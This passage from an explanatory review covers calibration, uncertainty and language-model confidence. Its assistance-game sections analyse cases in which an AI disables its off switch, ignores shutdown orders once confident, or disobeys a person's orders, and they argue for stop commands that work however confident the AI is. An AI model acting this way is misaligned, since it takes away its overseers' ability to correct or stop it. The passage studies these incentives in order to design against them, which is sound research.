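An AI that instead gave every patient 30%, the share of all 100 who have the disease, would have an ECE of zero, because 30% of the patients given that forecast are sick. But a doctor who already knew how common the disease was would learn nothing from it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) uses a similar forecaster in a proof. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated and always gives 1/2 to outcomes that are as likely as not.

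The second AI lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. When every forecast is the probability that a patient has the disease, this means separating sick patients from healthy ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The first AI has an AUC of 0.77. The second, which always gives 30%, has an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

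The Brier score reflects both properties. The AI that always gives 30% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, which is worse than the first AI's 0.178. Sorting patients into groups with different risks lowers the first AI's score by 0.045 from 0.21, and stating the wrong risks for two of those groups raises it by 0.0125. A developer with enough records could remove that 0.0125 by relabelling 50% as 40% and 80% as 60%. This would leave the AUC at 0.77, because the patients would stay in the same order. Better discrimination requires a better model or more information about each patient.

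The Brier score combines calibration with how well the predictions separate different outcomes, so it can't replace a direct check of calibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) points out that a model can be calibrated even when scores like this show that it is far from the best possible model.

### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

An AI's forecast can be vague because the outcome is partly random, in which case no one could do better, or because the AI hasn't seen enough similar cases. Researchers call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing interest in this distinction to practical uses of machine learning in which safety matters.

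Suppose an AI has learned from 1,000 photographs of a common type of mole, 500 of them cancerous, and from four photographs of a rare type, two of them cancerous. If it estimates the chance of cancer by counting, it gives 50% for both types. Then it receives ten more photographs of each type, and eight of each ten are cancerous. Its estimate rises only to 50.3% for the common type, but to 71% for the rare type.

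A doctor could respond differently to each kind of uncertainty if she knew which one she faced. For the common mole, more training photographs would not help, so she might take a biopsy or choose a course of action that is acceptable either way. For the rare mole, the 50% is barely evidence, so she might rely on her own judgement or ask a specialist who has seen more of these moles, and the developer could collect more photographs. A single percentage doesn't show this difference, but a range could, by being narrow for the common mole and wide for the rare one.

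The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the AI can observe. A biopsy can resolve uncertainty that no number of photographs would remove. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly argues that what counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that adding a second measurement can separate classes that overlapped before, but also spreads the past cases more thinly. For example, an AI that considers a patient's age and family history as well as her photograph has fewer past patients who resemble her in every respect.

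### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

Even an AI that is calibrated and discriminates well can mislead a user with her own view. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies a person who makes a yes-or-no decision about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. She forms her own confidence, in a few distinct levels, before she sees the AI's. She may know things the AI doesn't, and she wants the best average result.

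The main assumption of one proof is that a rational person responds to confidence in a consistent direction. If a doctor would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident of illness, she would also treat if both were 80% confident and nothing else had changed. The proof shows that in some situations no doctor who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the disease is more common among patients about whom she is more confident.

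The table below follows a pattern from their proof, with invented numbers. It covers 600 patients in six groups of 100.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI gives 40% | AI gives 50% | AI gives 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 ill | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20 ill | 80 ill | no patients |
| High | 80 ill | 20 ill | 80 ill |

The AI is calibrated. For example, of the 300 patients it gives a 40% chance of being ill, 120 are ill. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because the share of patients who are ill rises from 20% to 50% to 60% across her three confidence levels.

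If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the three groups in which 80 patients are ill, which gives 480 right decisions. But under this policy, when the AI gives 50%, the doctor must treat the patients about whom she has medium confidence and leave untreated those about whom she has high confidence. A doctor who responds consistently won't do that. The best she can do is treat everyone to whom the AI gives at least 50% and everyone about whom she is highly confident, which gives 420 right decisions. She and the AI would each make 360 alone, so together they achieve complementarity, but they still make 60 fewer right decisions than the best policy based on their two reports.

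The problem is that the AI's 50% averages two groups with very different risks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this problem can remain even when the AI reports the true probability given everything it can observe, because the doctor's confidence also depends on things the AI can't observe.

They call the missing property human alignment. It means that if the doctor's and the AI's confidence are both at least as high for one group of patients as for another, the first group should have at least as large a share of ill patients. In the table, the share falls from 80% to 20% as the doctor's confidence rises, which violates alignment by 60 percentage points. With perfect alignment, some consistent policy is also the best policy. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the loss from imperfect alignment is at most 2.5 times the remaining violation, so a violation of 2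 points would mean at most 5 fewer right decisions per 100.

The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the table, the AI would then give each group 20% or 80%, and a doctor who followed it would make 480 right decisions. However, she would have to record her own confidence before the AI reported, and the developer would need enough past cases with known outcomes at every level. The adjusted number would also include her judgement, so it would be more like a joint estimate than a second opinion.

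A user who gets feedback might learn how to use an AI's confidence even when it isn't aligned with her own, but alignment should make learning faster. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied a user who learns the true outcome after every decision. If she has three levels of confidence and the AI has 100, she may have to learn what to do for each of 300 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn three cut-offs on the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. The limit they prove on her losses while learning then no longer grows with the number of confidence levels the AI uses.

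Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the theory with 703 participants in a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. But these groups had also seen different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the distribution of cards the same and used the multicalibration remedy to change only the AI's numbers. The remedy reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12 and improved players' guesses by about 2 percentage points.

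### Prediction sets

Instead of a probability, an AI can give a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction is a method for making such lists. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure. With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, it works like this for an AI that diagnoses skin conditions:

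1. Collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the AI.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the AI gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave 70%, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the AI was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. Multiply the number of cases plus one by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
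4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least 15%. If it gives a new patient 55% for eczema, 25% for psoriasis, 16% for ringworm and 4% for melanoma, the list contains the first three.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores (ignoring ties). The list contains her true diagnosis exactly when its score takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90%. This guarantee holds even if the AI is poor, but its lists may then be too long to be useful.

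The 90% is an average over patients, not the probability that this patient's diagnosis is on her list. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) found applied papers that wrongly describe it as a personal measure of uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Lists that are always right for group A and always wrong for group B still meet the guarantee. The procedure also ignores how serious an omission is, which is why the list above could leave out melanoma.

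The figure is also an average over possible sets of 99 calibration cases. With any one set, the long-run rate would usually fall between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases, which typically narrows the range to between 88% and 92%.

A developer can protect smaller groups by calculating a separate cut-off for each, but at a 10% error rate each group needs at least nine calibration cases. With only eight, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the list must include every diagnosis to guarantee that error rate. A developer can also set a separate cut-off for each true diagnosis, so that the list includes melanoma for at least 90% of patients who have it.

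These guarantees may not hold if the data change. A clinic that buys a new camera or starts to see a different mix of patients can no longer assume that a new score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones. Some versions of the method reweight the old cases, which requires knowing how the data have changed, or adjust the cut-off as errors appear, which requires prompt feedback on the true answers.

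A list also gives the doctor less guidance than a calibrated probability, because it doesn't rank the diagnoses on it. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to use a list, such as checking whether it contains a diagnosis she has already made, or choosing the action with the least bad worst case. Her decisions depend on which method she uses, and the guarantee gives her no basis for choosing one.

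### What a report is worth

In decision theory, the value of a report is how much better an ideal user would do with it than without it. An ideal user knows how often each report and outcome occur together and always chooses the action with the best expected result. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with someone who must decide each night whether to salt a car park. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does freeze loses 100, so salting is worthwhile if the chance of freezing is above about 9%. Four kinds of night are equally common, with chances of freezing of 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% and 15.87%.

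Without a forecast, the ideal user knows only the average chance of frost, 7.96%, so she never salts and loses an average of 7.96 points a night. A forecast that shows the chance of frost lets her salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which reduces her average loss to 5.69 points. The forecast is worth the difference, 2.27 points a night. A display that shows only the expected temperature is worth nothing, because the expected temperature is 5°C every night.

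The same method can separate a poor report from poor use of a good one. Suppose the car park has only a warning light that comes on for the riskiest kind of night, and that its manager ignores the light half the time:

| | Average cost per night |
|---|---|
| Ideal user with no forecast | 7.96 |
| Actual manager with the warning light | 7.03 |
| Ideal user with the warning light | 6.09 |
| Ideal user with the full forecast | 5.69 |

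The light leaves out information worth 0.40 points, and the manager loses about 0.93 more by ignoring the light. Training him to use it would therefore help more than a better display. If he had only the expected temperature, training would not help.

The harm miscalibration does depends on the decision too. In the first table of forecasts, the AI gave 25 patients an 80% chance of being ill, but only 60% of them were. The error makes no difference for a cheap test that is worth doing above a 20% risk, because 60% and 80% lead to the same choice. But if an operation is worthwhile only above 70%, a doctor who believes the AI will operate on all 25 patients when she should operate on none. Hullman and colleagues note that ECE gives only a loose upper limit on such losses. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) instead bases its measure on the losses themselves, and *Smooth Calibration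 and Decision Making* (2025) describes that measure as the worst loss that miscalibration could cause in any decision with bounded stakes.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the ideal-user method to people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. They measure how often someone follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare that with how often an ideal user would. They then distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

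In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person is right on 80, the AI is right on 85, and they disagree on 25. Suppose the AI shows high confidence in 15 of the disagreements and is right in 12 of them, and shows low confidence in the other 10 and is right in 3. An ideal user follows the AI only when its confidence is high, so she settles 19 disagreements correctly and scores 89. A second user also follows the AI in 15 disagreements but picks them at random. She can expect to settle only 13 correctly and score 83, which is worse than the AI alone. She follows the AI as often as the ideal user does, so her lower score comes entirely from not using its confidence to decide when to follow it.

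Measurements of real decisions suggest that such losses can be large. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyzed an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes (videos faked with AI). It estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. Seeing the predictions raised people's figure only to 30%, even though the predictions contained half of the remaining 70 percentage points.

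## Theory: an AI that is unsure what the person wants

The confidence reports discussed so far concern facts, such as whether a patient is ill. An AI can also be unsure what the person it is helping wants. Suppose a traveller tells a booking assistant to get her a train ticket for tomorrow. One train takes two hours and costs £80, another takes four hours and costs £30, and the railway refunds neither ticket. The assistant is certain of these facts, but it can't tell which ticket to buy unless it knows whether she would rather save time or money. In breast screening, by contrast, everyone usually agrees that the aim is to find cancers, and the uncertainty is about what the image shows.

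More data about trains would not help the assistant work out what the traveller wants. She could tell it in a few seconds, so the assistant has to weigh the value of her answer against the trouble of getting it.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model, now usually called an assistance game, in which a robot acts for a person. The robot can stand for any AI. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, but only the person knows the value of θ, a quantity that describes her goal. The robot knows only how probable each value is. After every round, both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot scores well only if things go well by the person's own standards.

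The robot doesn't have to be programmed to ask questions, because knowing more about θ raises the expected reward. Asking, watching the person or waiting for her next move is therefore worthwhile whenever the gain outweighs any loss from doing so. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), agents learned to ask questions when they were trained with a partner and only the partner knew the task.

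The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of two kinds. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. A robot that assumes people always act as they would alone will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

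### What a question is worth

Suppose the booking assistant gives a 70% probability to goal A, saving time, and 30% to goal B, saving money. The right ticket is worth 10 to the traveller, a wrong one costs her 20, and a question costs 2 because it interrupts her. If the assistant buys the fast ticket at once, the expected result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the assistant asks and she answers correctly, it buys the right ticket, and the result is 10 − 2 = 8. Asking is far better than guessing, even though the assistant's first guess would probably have been right.

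If goal A has probability p, buying the fast ticket is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. This exceeds 8 only when p is above 28/30, or about 93%.

| Probability of goal A | Buy the fast ticket now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 8 |
| 70% | 1 | 8 |
| 90% | 7 | 8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8 |

This is Chow's rule for referring cases to an expert, with the traveller as the expert on her own goal. The question costs 2, and the right and wrong tickets differ by 30, so the assistant should act without asking only if it is at least 1 − 2/30, or about 93%, sure. If the wrong ticket cost her 100, the threshold would rise to about 98%. Watching can also be better than asking. If her expenses form would reveal the goal as clearly as her answer, at a cost of 1, reading it would be worth 9.

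The calculation works only if the assistant's probability is calibrated. If it assigns goal A a probability of 95% when A is the goal in only 80% of such cases, it will calculate an expected value of 8.5 and buy at once. The average result will be 4, half of what it would have got by asking.

The value of asking also depends on how often she answers correctly. If she misreads one question in ten, asking and following her answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 5. Buying the ticket at once is worth only 1 when the assistant is 70% sure, so it should still ask. If it were 90% sure, buying at once would be worth 7, so it should not ask.

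### Letting a person stop the AI

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* to an AI that a person can switch off. The AI is considering an action whose value only the person knows. It can disable the switch and act, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the person decide whether to stop it. Switching off has a value of 0.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 1, as before. Waiting lets a person who makes no mistakes allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Her decision is like an answer to a question, but it tells the robot only whether to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever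 the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

The result changes if the person makes mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. The table shows how many mistakes the robot should tolerate if the values are still 10 and −20 and the person is equally likely to err in either case.

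| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% sure gains so little from the person's decision that an error rate above 2% makes it better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

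σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If lightning tripped the switch instead of the person, and was equally likely to do so whether the action was good or bad, S would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

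Making the robot as unsure as possible would not solve this, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants waits when it should act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Their model also makes the switch the robot's only source of information about the goal. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

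### When the AI's model of the person is wrong

These results assume that the true goal is among those the AI considers. Suppose the booking assistant compares trains only on price and speed, and the traveller orders a ticket for a slower, more expensive train because it has a step-free carriage. No weighting of price and speed makes that ticket the best, so the assistant would treat her order as a mistake and buy a different one.

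Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated this problem with a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders and then does what it estimates to be best for her. If its model is correct, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if her orders are sometimes poor. When the model left out features that she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed.

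Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose that the robot obey the first few orders unconditionally and check whether the preferences it estimates from each order alone would lead to the action ordered. They nearly always should, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something, in which case the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

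The test won't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so an AI with the error takes the risky action even if the person teaches it which case applies or orders it to shut down. The error leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the AI can gain from the other 95%.

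Carey then makes the AI obey shutdown orders without calculating whether it should. The person can now get a positive average result of 0.9, but the loss returns if the AI can avoid situations in which the button works. Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module, rather than on the AI's whole model of human goals being right.

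An AI can also have the right list of goals but misjudge how people pursue them. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second can use one at the side or on top equally well. The robot assumes that she places blocks as she would if she were building alone. If she wants the first shape and puts a block at the side, the robot calculates that this move was certain under the first goal and 50% likely under the second, which doubles the odds of the first goal. A robot that began with 30% confidence in the first shape rises only to 46%, so it finishes the second. The robot would also have built the second shape if she had put the block on top, so she had no way to correct it in time.

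As a remedy, Lazarski and Fisac propose a robot that expects her to choose moves that reveal her goal. If she puts the block at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first shape, because she could have put it on top if she wanted the second. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one move is enough to reveal the goal in a special class of games in which both players can work out which move stands for which goal. Real people may not choose their moves so carefully, but they argue that such a robot would still respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result.

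### Deference that runs out

An assistant that keeps learning will eventually become sure enough to stop asking. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it can from people, an order to stop gives it no new information and so no reason to stop. MIRI directed the objection at Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, where much of the work on assistance games began.

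One reply is that an AI that has learned the goal should ignore mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. But this reply depends on the AI's confidence being justified, and an AI with the wrong list of possible goals can become very confident in one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that, but it has no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

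The objection is therefore much stronger combined with the previous one than alone. A designer could try to leave some probability for goals that nobody has listed, but as Carey notes, reasoning over every possible goal is far beyond any computer. That is a reason to have a stop command that works however confident the AI is.

### Goals that change

In the original game, θ never changes and the person knows it from the start, but people often find out what they want by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies a person who learns which options she likes from the rewards she receives, so her early choices are partly experiments. If the traveller takes the slow train once to see whether she can work on board, an assistant that treats the trip as evidence of a settled preference will keep booking slow trains.

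Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the goal to differ from round to round, but they fix the whole sequence before play begins. When goals can depend on earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits to learning how to help. Their proof concerns an adversary who picks the goals. Real people aren't trying to defeat their assistants, but their goals do often depend on what happened earlier. For example, asking the traveller "Would you like to save £50?" may make her care more about money. The assistance game doesn't specify whether the assistant should then serve the goal she had before the question or the one she has now.

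### The cost of computing an answer

The booking example has two goals and one decision. In a longer task, the AI has to plan over everything it might learn and everything the person might do in response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, which is much easier than the general case but still hard. Even in a single round, ten possible goals and five actions for each player give about 30 billion pairs of strategies.

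Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms for repeated one-round games that, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Both results concern the worst case, and the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which hardly anyone would do.

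Approximate methods can do well without a guarantee. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plans. There were more than 10^400 possible goals. A standard learning method failed because the assistant lost points for wrong blocks and learned to build almost nothing. The paper's method predicts the house and the person's next actions separately, then searches ahead. It cut the number of actions a simulated person needed from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

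Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a simulated person based partly on recordings of five people building houses. Simulated people who pursued the goal as efficiently as possible predicted real behaviour poorly, so even with faster computing, an assistant still needs a good model of the person. In most work, goals are also harder to write down than a grid of blocks.

### Helping without inferring a goal

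An AI can avoid some of these problems by helping people keep their options open instead of working out what they want. *AvE* (Du et al., 2020) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, defined as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states she can reach. With base-2 logarithms, someone who can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3. If a robot moves a box that blocked eight more, her empowerment rises to 4. The robot can do this without knowing which room she wants.

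Keeping the person's options open can't be expected to work as well as knowing their goal, and Du and colleagues say their method doesn't outperform an assistant that knows it. In the booking example, a flexible ticket valid on both trains might be worth 6 whichever goal she had. Buying it would be better than guessing, which is worth 1, but worse than asking, which is worth 8. Keeping options open is most useful when a question would take a lot of the person's time or attention, or when they couldn't answer it.

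Some goals also require giving up options. A man who wants to stop gambling may ask his bank to block payments to casinos, and an assistant that maximised his options would leave those payments unblocked. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024), which develops a later version of the approach, describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the approach's main risk. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds that an assistant can increase its user's empowerment at the expense of bystanders, for example if the robot pushes the box out of her way and into someone else's doorway.

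## Measurements of AI systems: does stated confidence match accuracy?

An assistant needs calibrated confidence to decide whether to ask a question or guess, and a doctor needs it to judge how much to trust a suggested diagnosis. Image classifiers normally output a probability for every category. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, output text, so researchers have to get a confidence figure another way. They mostly use four methods, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

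### Getting a figure from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The simplest measure of confidence is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't show these probabilities to users. This average also measures how likely the model is to use particular words, not how likely its answer is to be correct. A model asked when the Tay Bridge collapsed may split its probability between "1879" and "in December 1879", although both are correct.

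Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. But the number depends on how the request is worded, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most benchmarks use a single wording. Small models may also give almost the same number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

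In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues combined these two methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. This requires a second query. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) refines the method by adding the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE".

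Another approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. If 8 of 10 answers are 1879, the confidence is 80%. Ten answers take about ten times as much compute as one, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found a measure based on repeated sampling to be the most robust of those it tested. But repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

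The fourth method is a probe, a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside the language model to predict whether its answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run, but its developer needs access to the language model's internals and a set of questions with known answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the models' stated confidence was little better than chance. Small models therefore contain some information about their likely errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

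Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared three of these methods on the same answers in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to reason step by step on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on more such questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, science and maths.

| Method | Calibration error, familiar | AUC, familiar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUC, unfamiliar |
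|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The model got 63% of the familiar questions right. If it had claimed to be 100% sure every time, its calibration error would have been 0.37 and its AUC 0.50, which match the figures in the top row. The token probabilities were also far too high, because the model's reasoning had usually determined the answer before the model wrote it out. They still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly often, so a developer could relabel them to get a useful signal. The probe was much better calibrated on familiar questions but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and it was very poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

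Studies disagree about which method is best for measuring a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one that favours stated numbers over probabilities, one that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favours agreement among samples over stated numbers. It shows that the measuring procedure can change which method looks better, even when the answers are the same.

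The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on the intended use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models as detectors of unsafe content and hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). With false alarms limited to 1% of acceptable items, models caught an average of 15.5% of the bad items using their stated confidence if they reasoned first, and 10% if they didn't. Using token probabilities worked better. One likely reason is that models state the same few round numbers repeatedly, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold.

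### Results on hard and easier tasks

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Testers ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then report a calibration error (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). This measure is like ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so large gaps count more. When the test first appeared, models typically had calibration errors above 80 percentage points and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

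The table below gives later results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The last column is a simple calculation of the approximate error each model would have had if it had always claimed to be 100% sure.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
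| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro, but its stated confidence was hardly more informative than a claim of certainty on every question. By autumn 2026, the most accurate entry on the leaderboard got 54.8% of questions right and had a calibration error of 39. The entry with the lowest error, 20, got 46.5% right. Part of the improvement in error since the launch comes from higher accuracy alone, because even a model that always claims certainty has a smaller error if it is right more often. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) argues for comparing models at equal accuracy, which can change their ranking.

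These errors probably make the models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because the exam includes only questions that several leading models got wrong. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200 questions, the model would have 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. This effect is strongest for the models used to select the questions, but the same questions may also mislead later models.

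Some of the exam's official answers were also wrong, so confident right answers were scored as overconfident errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and retested Gemini 3 Pro. The model's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full exam and from 74 to 45 on the revised questions, but both are still very large. This measure is also one of six tests in a Center for AI Safety index that ranks models by risk, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

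Calibration can be far better when the model is given a text that contains the answer. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), two leading models read police crash reports and estimated the probability that particular facts about each crash were true. Measured against human readings of the same reports, one model's calibration error over 2,465 judgements was only 0.27 percentage points. The other leading model and a specialised one had errors of between 2 and 3 points, and both overestimated how common the facts were. The paper concludes that calibration depends on the individual model rather than the type of model. The contrast with Humanity's Last Exam shows that it also depends heavily on the task.

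People can be better calibrated than models on some hard questions. *GRACE* (2025) used quiz questions that reveal their clues one at a time, so answering too early is risky. The top human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models, but the study tested only models available by early 2025.

### How training rewards guessing

Language models often start out fairly well calibrated and become less so later in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed, which is a proper scoring rule. If the model systematically gave some kinds of text too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a limited version of this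 argument. It also reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning (training that rewards some outputs over others).

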